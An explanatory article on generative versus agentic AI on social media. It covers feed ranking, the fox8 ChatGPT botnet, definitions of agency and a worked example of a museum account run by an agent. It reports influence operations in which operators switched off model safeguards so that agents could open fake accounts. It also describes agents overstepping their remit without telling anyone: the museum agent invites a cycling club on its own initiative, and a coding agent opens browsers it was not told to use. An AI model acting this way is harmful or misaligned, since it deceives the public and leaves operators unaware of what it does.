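# Agentic AI and generative AI on social media: what changes when systems plan and act without supervision

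## Generative models, agents and social media accounts

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video when a person asks for it. Agentic AI uses the same kind of model to pursue a goal. Software built around the model takes in what is happening, chooses a step, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one. On social media, generative AI can write a post for someone to publish, while an agentic system can run the account. It can find a conversation, write and publish a reply, and react to the responses, possibly for weeks, without a person approving each step.

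The word "agentic" became common only in 2024. Automated accounts existed many years earlier, and agents use the same platform features as those programs did.

### What a generative model does with a prompt

A generative model is a trained system that produces new material in response to an input, called a prompt. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, runs on large language models, which produce text. The developer trains such a model on a huge quantity of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model becomes good at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a baker asks for a cheerful post about rye bread, "Fresh" may get a much higher probability than "Invoice" as the opening word. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs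 the model again on the longer text, repeating this about fifty times to produce a short post.

Developers usually train the language model further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Many image generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains.

Either way, the output is data. A language model can produce the sentence "I have posted this to your page", but the sentence is true only if another program posted it. The model has no password, no connection to the platform and no bank card, so it cannot post, follow or buy anything. The baker has to copy the text into the app and post it, or decide that it is no good and delete it.

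Developers enable a model to act by giving it tools. They write small programs, such as one that searches posts and one that publishes a reply, and explain in the model's prompt what each does and how to request it. When the model writes a request in the right format, an ordinary program recognises it and carries it out. The program then adds the result (the reply is online, or the platform returned an error) to the model's input and runs the model again. OpenAI built a standard way of doing this into its developer service in 2023, and in late 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside tools. The surrounding program holds the passwords and limits what the model can do. A model can write a request to buy advertising, but the request has no effect unless someone has supplied a tool for it. An agent is a system that keeps running this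 loop in pursuit of a goal, and its operator is the person or organisation that sets the goal and lets the agent run.

### Accounts, and how software reaches them

An account is an identity on a platform, with a name, usually a picture, and a history. Whoever controls it can post, reply, share and like other people's posts, follow other accounts and send private messages. The platform receives these actions as requests from a device or a program, and it cannot directly see who or what composed them.

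Software can send such requests through an application programming interface, or API, a set of commands that the platform offers to other programs. The program sends a digital key and an instruction such as "publish this text", without opening the website. Newspapers and shops schedule their posts this way. The platform knows which key sent each request, so it can limit the number of requests, charge for them or cut a user off, as Twitter did in 2023 when it suspended free access for researchers. A program can also automate a browser, in which case it opens the ordinary website, reads the page, fills in the text box and clicks. This is slower and tends to break when the layout changes, but it needs no key from the platform, and its traffic looks more like a person's.

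People also trade accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation in Pakistan that mass-produced about 575,000 accounts, most of them dormant. Meta believes the makers were storing the accounts to use once they were older.

### How a ranked feed determines what people see

Who sees a post depends on the feed, the stream of posts that a user scrolls through. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes three ways for a post to travel. In the subscription model, it reaches the people who follow its author. In the network model, those people can reshare it to their own followers, so it may spread far beyond the original audience. In the algorithmic model, the platform predicts which users are likely to react to the post and shows it to them, whether or not they have heard of the author. Platforms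 mix the three, but over two decades they have moved towards the algorithmic model, with TikTok furthest along. Ranking matters even where users choose whom to follow, because few scroll to the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of its ranking code, so its feed is the easiest to describe in detail. In the notes to that code, X (2026) explains that the "For You" feed collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts by strangers that match the user's past behaviour. A model then estimates, for each candidate post, how likely this user is to take each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The ranking score is a weighted sum:

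score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, so a post ranks lower if many people would want to be rid of it.

X released the code in January 2026 without the numerical weights, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) noted. It published the weights in August. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's ranking, reports that the weight on a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0. A predicted 2% chance of a reply used to add 0.27 to a post's score and now adds 0.10. Anyone who built accounts around provoking replies, by hand or with software, has to adapt to such a change.

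Attention is also very uneven. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a TikTok account's most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median one, and nobody can reliably predict which video that will be. This favours people who can easily make many attempts. X lowers the score of an author who appears repeatedly in the same feed. This restrains one busy account but not a hundred accounts that each post a little, although X has separate spam filters.

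There is some evidence that the order of posts changes what people think as well as what they click. In a 2023 experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that turned off ranking on Meta's platforms found no political effect, so the result may not apply to other platforms' feeds.

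### Scripted bots and troll farms

The first automated accounts followed rules that a programmer had written in advance. A scripted bot might repost everything one politician posted, follow anyone who used a certain hashtag, or send the same advertisement to thousands of people. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, observe that such bots typically could not create a realistic persona or hold a natural conversation. People wrote the texts, chose the targets and updated the rules as the news changed, and they used the software to act at high volume.

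Operations that needed to hold conversations hired people to do it. A troll farm pays staff to post under false identities. The best known was Russia's Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, whose employees posed as Americans around the 2016 presidential election. They could argue, joke and follow the news, which no script of the time could do, but each additional conversation took more staff time. The agency closed in 2023. In 2026, Meta removed a network that it traced to Russians, some of whom it had previously suspected of ties to the agency.

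### The fox8 network

With a language model, an operator could automate the conversation too. The best-documented early case is fox8, a network of Twitter accounts that Yang and Menczer of Indiana University named and described in July 2023.

Yang and Menczer found the botnet because its operator was careless. When a request broke OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT typically returned a standard refusal containing the words "as an AI language model". A program that sends the model's output straight to Twitter will publish the refusal too. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226, posted by 9,112 accounts. Most of these accounts were probably innocent. In a sample of 100, they judged 76 to be people posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output. But among the rest they noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three dubious websites, including fox8.news,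 which is unrelated to the genuine news outlet at fox8.com. They then collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three.

The accounts looked like they belonged to people interested in cryptocurrency. Most were more than seven years old, far older than the websites, which were registered in February 2023. The accounts posted selfies copied from other sites. Their activity was a plausible mixture of original tweets (26%), replies (36%) and reposts (38%), but the mixture varied much less from one account to another than it does among human users. A pair of fox8 accounts was about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair from a comparison group of accounts that had discussed AI. The average fox8 account had only 74 followers, about 14 of them other members of the network.

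As far as Yang and Menczer could tell, ChatGPT contributed only the words. They suspect that a single set of probabilities, fixed beforehand, governed how often each account posted, replied or reposted. The 1,205 tweets that revealed the use of ChatGPT are consistent with this. About 81% were refusals to write harmful content, and another 12% were responses to requests the model could not fulfil. In one of these, ChatGPT wrote that an AI language model "cannot browse Twitter" and so could not reply to particular tweets. The operator's program had apparently requested a reply without including the tweet, and the model had no tool for fetching it. People had built the websites, picked the subject, written the prompts and set the rules of activity, but it is very unlikely that anyone read the tweets before they were posted.

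Bot-detection software performed poorly. Botometer, a widely used tool that scores Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, rated nearly all of the fox8 accounts as human. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, gave even the tweets containing refusals a near-zero probability of being machine-written. OpenAI's own detector separated fox8 from human accounts fairly well in a balanced test set. But when Yang and Menczer ran it on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it flagged 815, although they believed such bots were still rare at the time. It also scored very short tweets such as "thank you" as machine-written. Yang and Menczer's method of finding bots is itself biased because it catches only operators who let refusals through, and fox8's operators could have avoided it by filtering out one phrase.

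### Accounts run by agents

Yang and Menczer expected fully autonomous bots to come next. They pointed to AutoGPT and BabyAGI, free programs from 2023 that ran a language model in a loop with tools and that a programmer could fairly easily connect to a Twitter account. In such an account, the model's output also determines which posts to answer, whom to follow and when to drop a subject that nobody responds to. The fox8 operator had apparently left these decisions to fixed rules.

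By 2026 such accounts had appeared in political campaigns. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a news report that relies largely on unnamed US officials and security researchers, describes agents that opened their own accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted from them. People still chose the purpose and selected Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. In most cases they also switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating a fake account.

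Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of an account's work a person still does, and the labels in use do not make this clear. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, and more than 80% of that material came from "Agentic AI Accounts", their term for accounts that specialise in producing and distributing AI content by automated means. Someone who uses an image generator and a scheduling program but chooses every topic personally could fit that description.

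Influence operations run by people continue alongside agentic ones. In August 2026 Meta wrote that it had not yet seen hostile groups use agentic systems "extensively at scale", and that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still kept them from fully automating their operations. Two months later OpenAI exposed several influence campaigns whose staff had been using ChatGPT. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operatives had also used it to write updates for their bosses.

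## Where generating ends and acting begins

The Russian operatives whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 were using generative AI: they asked ChatGPT for text and decided themselves what to do with it. The agents that US officials described the same year were agentic AI, because they opened accounts and posted from them. Few people would dispute either label, but many accounts fall in between. A model may write every post for a program that handles everything else, or a person may approve the model's drafts almost without looking. Whether such a system counts as an agent depends on the definition, which researchers were already debating decades before ChatGPT.

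### A test from the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, companies and researchers were calling many kinds of software "agents". Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared about ten definitions and asked whether a payroll program would qualify under several of them. The best-known definition came from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, where an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. If receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent under this definition.

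Franklin and Graesser's own definition is narrower. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, and it senses and acts on that environment over time. It pursues its own agenda, which a designer may have built in, and its actions affect what it senses later. The payroll program fails this last condition because calculating people's pay from the hours they worked does not normally change the hours it will read next month. The program also runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again. A thermostat turns on the heating and later reads a higher temperature. Franklin and Graesser accept that this makes it an agent, and treat that as a risk of proposing any definition. They think an ordinary spell checker fails, but one that corrected mistakes as a person typed might pass.

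For a social media account, the practical question is whether the system's output changes its own next input. The change has to come through the environment because a language model already takes each token it generates as input before computing the next, and nobody wants to call every text generator an agent for that reason.

Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment. Franklin and Graesser point out that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a place without light. A chatbot comes close to being an agent within a conversation, since its answers influence what the user types next, but it is not an agent on the platform, where it can neither read the feed nor post. Franklin and Graesser add that an agent needs no other entity to supply its input or use its output, and a chatbot used to draft a post relies on a person for both.

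Information theory offers a way to measure the same property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, mention a quantity called empowerment, which captures how far a system can influence its future sensory inputs through its actions. In its usual form it is

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the system's action, S is what it senses afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S. The maximum is over all the ways the system could choose its actions. If a program has four possible actions and each reliably leads it to sense something different, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it senses nothing, or senses the same thing whatever it does, its empowerment is zero. On a real platform, the same reply may get forty responses on Monday and none on Tuesday, and this unpredictability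 lowers empowerment and makes it hard to estimate. Empowerment measures how much a system could influence what it senses, whether or not it uses that ability.

### Six ways to run an account

Definitions are easier to compare on particular cases. Suppose the baker who wanted a post about rye bread has these options (the scripted bot would suit a political campaign better than a bakery):

- A chatbot drafts a post. The baker copies it into the app and publishes it.
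- A scheduler asks a model for a post every morning and publishes it at nine. It never looks at the responses.
- A scripted bot reposts everything that one politician posts. It contains no generative model.
- An assistant reads the account's comments and statistics, keeps a plan for the coming weeks and proposes posts and replies. It publishes each one after the baker clicks once to approve it.
- A reply program sends every new comment to a model and posts whatever comes back. It keeps no record of earlier comments.
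- A growth agent has tools for reading, posting and following, keeps notes on what it has tried, and has a single instruction: "grow this account".

The growth agent clearly passes Franklin and Graesser's test because it posts, reads the response and uses it to choose what to post next. The scheduler starts by itself, but it fails the test because yesterday's post has no effect on anything it reads today. Franklin and Graesser considered a similar case when they wondered whether IBM's definition of an agent would cover a payroll program that "called itself on a certain day of the month".

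The scripted bot fails the test too, since reposting a politician does not normally change what the politician posts. But other scripted bots would pass. Some follow strangers, check a few days later who has followed back, and unfollow the rest. These bots act partly to change what they will read, using fixed rules and no AI. So the test identifies feedback but cannot by itself distinguish AI agents from older scripted bots.

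The reply program is harder to classify. Its replies provoke further comments, which it then reads. Two such programs that came across each other's accounts could keep exchanging replies until somebody stopped them. But the program does not reply *in order to* get more comments, whereas a thermostat heats a room in order to read a higher temperature. The program meets Franklin and Graesser's definition if an effect on later input is enough, but not if the system has to aim at that effect. Their wording permits either reading, and they expected the definition to fail in borderline cases.

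### Agency as a matter of degree

Many researchers have since given up looking for a single line. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics and regard a system as more agentic the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
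- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. The researcher no longer has to decide which papers are relevant, but also loses control over that decision. The baker makes the same trade in moving from the chatbot to the growth agent, which is left to decide what to post, when, and to whom.

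Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from the ability to work for a long time without an operator. They call many factory robots autonomous but not agentic, because the robots have that ability but act only within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Similarly, a scripted bot can repost all night with nobody watching, but a programmer specified every step.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity ranges from no goal, to goals the system must break into subgoals, to goals it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Unlike Chan and colleagues, they set a minimum for agency, which excludes anything that cannot influence an environment or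 that pursues no goal.

Their own ratings suggest that these scales don't capture the step from writing to acting well. They gave ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control got 3, 3, 4 and 3. A system that can operate a browser therefore scores the same on generality as one that can only write, and only one point higher on the other three scales. The chatbot would also score higher than the scripted bot on goal complexity and generality, although only the bot acts on the platform.

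One problem is the efficacy scale, which distinguishes simulated environments, "mediated" ones, where people must act on the system's output for it to affect the world, and physical ones, where the system handles objects. A program that publishes a post by itself fits none of these, because it acts outside a simulation, needs no person to act on its output and handles no objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their matrix as initial guidance that needs refinement, and for social media it would need a fourth kind of environment.

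*The Influence Evolution* (Muñoz and Pericàs Riera, 2025), a policy brief from the German Council on Foreign Relations, offers a simpler scheme made for social media. It arranges online personas by how far people control them and how open they are about it. Aitana López, an invented persona presented as a fitness enthusiast from Barcelona, has hundreds of thousands of followers and reportedly earns up to €10,000 a month. Staff at a modelling agency design her appearance and manage everything she does online, so the account is not agentic, however artificial she looks. Openness is also separate from agency, because an agent that labels itself as AI is still an agent.

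Muñoz and Pericàs Riera also imagine a day in the life of a fully autonomous influencer, which they considered speculative in May 2025. It produces a video at seven in the morning, posts a motivational quote with a selfie at nine, and posts a sponsored review at one. A scheduler could do all of that. The system first uses the results of its own actions at six in the evening, when it analyses the day's engagement and adjusts the next day's content.

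### Definitions that draw a line

Treating agency as a matter of degree makes it hard to decide whether a rule or benchmark applies to a system. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) complains that two papers at the same conference could both be about "agents" when one linked language models together to make medical decisions and the other trained players for hide-and-seek. Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, make lasting, observable changes to its environment, pursue a goal through several planned steps while adapting to circumstances, and keep some representation of its environment from one interaction to the next.

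Simple chatbots fail these requirements. The scheduler would also fail because it has no plan, as would the reply program because it treats each comment as if it were the first. The systems Bent accepts as agents include a robot vacuum cleaner and a personal assistant that books travel but asks its user to confirm significant decisions. If asking for confirmation does not disqualify the travel assistant, requiring one click of approval should not disqualify the baker's assistant. Bent calls language models with tools an edge case, and whether one qualifies depends on how it is built.

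AI companies differ on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from two of them. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition describes a service and could cover even the scheduler, which publishes a post every morning without help. Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model controls the process, so it excludes both the scheduler and the reply program, where a programmer fixed the order of the steps in advance and the model only fills in the text.

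Programmers seem to be converging on a definition of "agent" close to Anthropic's. The developer Willison avoided the word for years because everybody meant something different by it, then settled in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A few weeks later, Willison complained that OpenAI's vaguer definitions were still causing confusion. The loop restores Franklin and Graesser's last clause, because the result of each action returns to the model before the next one, though having a model choose the actions is new.

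Vague definitions also cause problems for users. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study in which people were unsure what agents could do and when they had to step in themselves. Some hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

### "AI agents" and "agentic AI"

Many writers call generative AI reactive and agentic AI proactive, but "reactive" describes the difference poorly. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 papers, gives a good example of the difference: generative AI can suggest a holiday itinerary, while agentic AI can also make the bookings and check that they don't clash with other plans. On social media, a scheduler can run without a person prompting it and still do nothing more than generate and publish posts. A program that replies to comments acts on the platform all day, even though it waits for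 a comment each time. Software can write prompts as easily as people can, so the absence of a human prompt is weak evidence that a system is agentic.

Other papers divide the field into three categories. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025) give the most detailed version in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*. In their scheme, generative AI turns a prompt into content, an "AI agent" is a single system that uses tools to carry out a specific task, and "agentic AI" consists of several specialised agents that divide up a larger goal, communicate and share memory. They compare a smart thermostat, which they call an AI agent, with a smart home in which separate agents for weather, energy prices and security coordinate.

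The scheme has its own problems. Sapkota and colleagues describe AI agents as systems driven by language and image models, which excludes a thermostat. In one table they give AI agents a planning horizon of a single step, but in the text they say that these agents carry out multi-step workflows, such as AutoGPT compiling a market analysis.

Later papers use the same three terms but don't agree on what separates AI agents from agentic AI. *Agentic AI in Product Management* (2025) follows Sapkota and colleagues in calling AI agents an intermediate step between generative models and fully agentic systems. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes agentic AI by its greater autonomy, reasoning, planning and coordination "across tools or environments", which a single agent could manage alone. Singapore's governance framework of January 2026, which Raji and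 Bashir quote, defines agentic AI as systems that plan across multiple steps "using AI agents", but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

The number of agents is a bad criterion for deciding what counts as agentic AI on social media. The three-way split excludes a single agent that runs an account for a year but includes a team of three that plans, researches and writes a report, even if the report goes to a person and the team never touches anything outside its own files. How agents work together matters a great deal, but it is a separate question from whether they act. Letting agentic AI cover systems of one or more agents is simpler and fits ordinary usage, since Bent notes that people already use "agent" and "agentic" interchangeably.

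### How the definitions sort the six cases

None of these researchers rated the baker's six options, so the verdicts below are based on the wording of their definitions, and some are debatable. Bent and Willison share a column because their definitions lead to the same verdict in every case, though for different reasons.

| Case | Franklin and Graesser | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent; Willison | Sapkota and colleagues |
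|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot drafts a post | No | Very low: a person does the posting | Moderate, like ChatGPT-3.5 | Not an agent | Generative AI |
| Scheduler | No: reads no results | Low: direct impact, no planning | Low: one simple task | Not an agent | Generative AI |
| Scripted bot | No, but other scripts would pass | Low: direct impact, every step specified | Low: one simple task | Not an agent | Ordinary automation |
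| Assistant with one-click approval | Unclear: needs a person to release its output | Fairly high, except for directness | Fairly high, except for autonomy | Agent | AI agent |
| Reply program | Yes, if an effect on later input is enough | Middling: direct impact, no planning | Low to moderate: acts alone, simple goal | Not an agent | AI agent |
| Growth agent | Yes | High on all four | High, especially autonomy and goal complexity | Agent | AI agent; agentic AI only if several work together |

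The definitions differ most over the reply program and least over the chatbot and the growth agent. Sapkota and colleagues list customer service chatbots as AI agents, so they would presumably include the reply program too. Bent would exclude it because it has no plan or memory, and Willison would exclude it because the model never picks a tool.

Most of the disagreement is over two questions. Franklin and Graesser ask whether the results of the system's actions come back to it, while Anthropic and Willison emphasise whether the model chooses what to do next. The answer to both is no for the scheduler and yes for the growth agent. For the reply program, only the first answer is yes, because the model decides how to reply but not whether to reply or to whom.

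An agent in the modern sense is a system built on a generative model that repeatedly observes, decides and acts in pursuit of a goal. By this definition, the reply program is a scripted bot with a generative model inside it, much as the fox8 accounts appear to have been. Small changes would make it an agent. If its programmer gave it the goal of keeping customers happy and let the model ignore some comments, or look up who wrote them before answering, the model would be choosing its own steps.

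An assistant that needs one-click approval is still an agent, because it observes, plans and chooses. The click limits its autonomy, which is how much it does between human decisions. How well the click works as a check depends on whether the person reads what they approve.

### Is "agentic" only a marketing word?

People complained about the word "agent" before there were computers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the British judge Lord Herschell, who wrote in 1897 that no word is "more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'". In 1995 the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings warned that it might become a "noise term".

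There is good evidence that sellers now abuse the term "agentic AI." The research firm Gartner calls it "agent washing" when companies rename chatbots and assistants as agents without adding much. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reported Gartner's estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were genuine. Researchers have also objected to the term. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) asks whether it is a buzzword for ideas that researchers in intelligent agents and multi-agent systems have understood for decades.

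A more serious objection is that the contrast between generative and agentic AI is false. The same language model can draft a post in a chat window and run the growth agent. In both cases the model only produces text, and an ordinary program of a kind that existed in the 1990s publishes the agent's posts. On this view, agentic AI is generative AI plus a script, and the new name makes it sound like a new kind of machine.

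The distinction concerns the whole system rather than the model alone. Suppose the baker withdraws the growth agent's permission to post. It can still read and plan, but it can only produce drafts, which the baker has to post. If the baker restores the permission but stops the system from seeing any responses, it becomes an elaborate scheduler. The model is the same in each version. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise write that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and its tools.

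*The AI Agent Index* (2025) observes that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, whereas agentic systems can cause it directly. The baker can delete an insulting reply to a customer if a chatbot only drafts it, but if the growth agent sends it, the customer may read it before the baker does.

Some people object to calling software an agent because it seems to excuse the people behind it. Chan and colleagues share this worry but still accept the term. They compare agentic systems to employees, whose employers can be liable for their actions, and argue that attributing agency to a system doesn't shift responsibility away from humans.

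Generative and agentic AI can share the same underlying model. An agent generates every post it writes, so it inherits the model's faults, including invented facts and biased text. A product's label is also a poor guide to what it does. Sapkota and colleagues treat ChatGPT as an AI agent when it decides to search the web before answering, so the same product can count as generative for one question and agentic for the next. A buyer learns more by asking what the system can read, what it can do without permission, and whether it receives the results of its actions.

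The model matters too, so it goes a little too far to say that everything depends on the system and its permissions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute Claude's higher score for goal complexity to its stronger reasoning, which is a property of the model. Their comparison changes both the model and the tools, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A weak model with the growth agent's permissions could still post, reply and follow strangers at all hours, but it would probably not grow the account.

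## How an agent runs a social media account

Suppose a town museum has an exhibition on the history of the bicycle. It closes in a month, and too few people are coming. A staff member types a request: "Get more people to visit our bicycle exhibition."

A generative model responds in a few seconds, perhaps with three draft posts, a hashtag and some advice about using photographs. One of the drafts may be very good. But the model has no data from the museum's account, so it may suggest something that did badly last month, and it gets no information about what happens to the drafts. The staff member has to pick one, post it, read the replies and make another request.

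An agent treats the same sentence as a goal. It first reads the account, then keeps posting, replying and checking the results until the exhibition closes or somebody stops it.

### The parts of an agent

The generative model is the only part of an agent that writes or chooses anything. Activity on the museum's account doesn't change the model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training. If the posts improve during the week, it is because the model is given better notes.

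The notes are necessary because the model retains nothing from one run to the next. It can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and everything that should affect its next choice has to be in that text, including the goal, the list of tools and the latest replies. Anything the agent will need later has to be saved in a file or database outside the model. Developers call this the agent's memory, though the model has to reread it on each run.

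The agents on the simulated platform in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) have three components: a persona, a memory of past interactions, and an action policy for choosing what to do next. An agent on a real platform needs a few more components.

| Part | What it does | What it stores for the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Set the goal, the persona and the limits | The staff member's request, a friendly tone, a ban on spending money |
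| Model | Reads the context window and writes the next step | Only what it learned in training |
| Context window | Holds the text for one decision | New replies, a selection of notes, the list of tools |
| Memory | Keeps notes from one cycle to the next | Past posts and their results, questions people asked, opening hours |
| Plan | Divides the goal into smaller tasks | "Tell local cyclists", "answer questions within the hour" |
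| Tools | Carry out the model's requests | The keys for posting, replying and reading statistics |
| Control program | Starts each cycle, runs the tools and enforces the limits | A timetable and a log of every action |

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose the control program starts a cycle every half hour from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. At 8 a.m. on Monday, the tools fetch new replies, new posts by other people that mention the town or cycling, and updated statistics for earlier posts. Because this is the first cycle, the agent also reads the museum's last thirty posts. Most got fewer than ten likes, but a photograph of a penny-farthing got sixty.

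The model writes a short note of anything worth keeping, and the control program saves it with the date. After a few weeks, the notes no longer fit in the context window, or there are so many that the model overlooks the useful ones. Many agents therefore score each note by how recent it is and how closely it matches the current task, then load only the highest-scoring notes. As a result, some notes are never used, and an incorrect note that scores well can cause errors each time it is loaded.

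The model has to break the goal of "more visitors" into tasks its tools can do, because no tool can achieve that goal directly. On Monday it writes four tasks: tell local cyclists about the exhibition, mention the closing date every few days, answer practical questions within the hour, and find out which objects people like. The plan is only text, which the control program saves with the notes and includes in the model's input at the next cycle.

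The model then chooses an action by writing a request for one of its tools. These let it post, reply, follow someone or search, and a sensible designer also includes an option to do nothing. Without that option, the agent would post something every half hour. On Monday morning, it writes a request to publish the penny-farthing photograph again, with the closing date.

The control program checks the request against the limits, such as a maximum of four posts a day, and sends it to the platform. The platform returns a confirmation or an error. If the picture is too large, the error message goes into the context window and the model can request a smaller version, whereas a scheduler would fail to post that day.

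In later cycles, the agent measures the response by fetching the number of views, likes, replies and reposts. A post may collect replies for a day or more, so the agent needs a record of each post's age to compare an hour-old post fairly with an older one.

The model periodically compares the results with its plan and revises the plan. In Orlando and colleagues' 50-round simulation, the agents chose what to do in each round based on feedback on their earlier posts, their remembered activity and the content the platform recommended. In one version, they also reviewed their engagement figures every five rounds and recommended changes for the next five. Revising the plan after every post would be a mistake for a small museum, because the difference between eight likes and eleven is mostly luck.

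Running the cycle costs little. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The museum's week has 168 half-hourly cycles. If each used 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the model would cost about $20 a week, and many smaller models would cost much less.

### The rest of the week

By Monday evening the photograph has twelve likes, and someone has asked whether the building has a lift. On Tuesday the agent reads the museum website's access page, replies that there is one, and saves the answer in case someone else asks.

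On Wednesday the agent posts a close-up of an odd metal tool from the exhibition and asks what it was for. By evening the post has 200 replies, more than the account received in the whole previous month.

On Thursday, while searching for posts about cycling, the agent finds that a local club's Sunday ride ends two streets from the museum. It replies to the club and invites the riders to finish at the exhibition. The staff member's request did not mention clubs, or approaching people who had never written to the museum. The invitation is a good idea, and a keen employee might have had it too, but an employee would probably have told somebody. On Sunday thirty cyclists arrive. The two people on duty have not heard about the invitation, and there is nowhere to put the bicycles.

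The request gave a goal but not a method, so the model had to choose one. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes a real case that was just as harmless. Willison gave a coding agent a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar, told it to look for the cause in the software the program depended on, and stepped away. A few minutes later, the agent was opening windows in Firefox and then Safari to examine the scrollbar. Willison had not told it to use a browser and had not thought it could control one in that way.

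Operators can forbid particular actions, such as contacting strangers, but only those they think of beforehand. The museum would have thought of rules about spending money, but probably not about bicycle parking.

### How errors add up

A chatbot's mistake produces one bad draft, but an agent takes many steps and can go wrong at each one. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* steps all succeed is *p*ⁿ. If each step is 99% reliable, an agent completes 20 steps without a failure about 82% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time. For the museum's 168 cycles, counting each as a single step, the figure is about 18%.

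Real agents can do better because they notice and repair some of their mistakes. If an agent catches nine out of ten errors before they do any harm, the reliability of each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and a run of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time. Some mistakes can't be fully repaired. For example, deleting a rude reply doesn't undo its effect on someone who has already read it.

The museum doesn't need the agent to get everything right all week, either. If the agent misunderstands a question on Tuesday, that doesn't make Wednesday's post worse. The formula fits tasks in which each step depends on the previous one, such as arranging a school visit with a coach and a guide, better than it fits a series of separate posts.

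Memory can make things worse than the formula suggests, because it connects steps that would otherwise be separate. Suppose the museum now closes at four, but its website still shows last year's hours. The agent saves "open until five" and repeats this in every post and reply. These errors are correlated because they all come from the outdated page, and the agent won't catch them by rereading that page. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about bias. A slanted search result early in a task can shape later decisions and tool calls, and it is then hard to trace the outcome to any one component.

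### How reliable agents are at computer tasks

In January 2025 OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator, its first agent for using websites, completed 58% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of working imitation websites that includes a discussion forum. It completed 38% of the tasks in OSWorld, which tests the use of a whole desktop computer.

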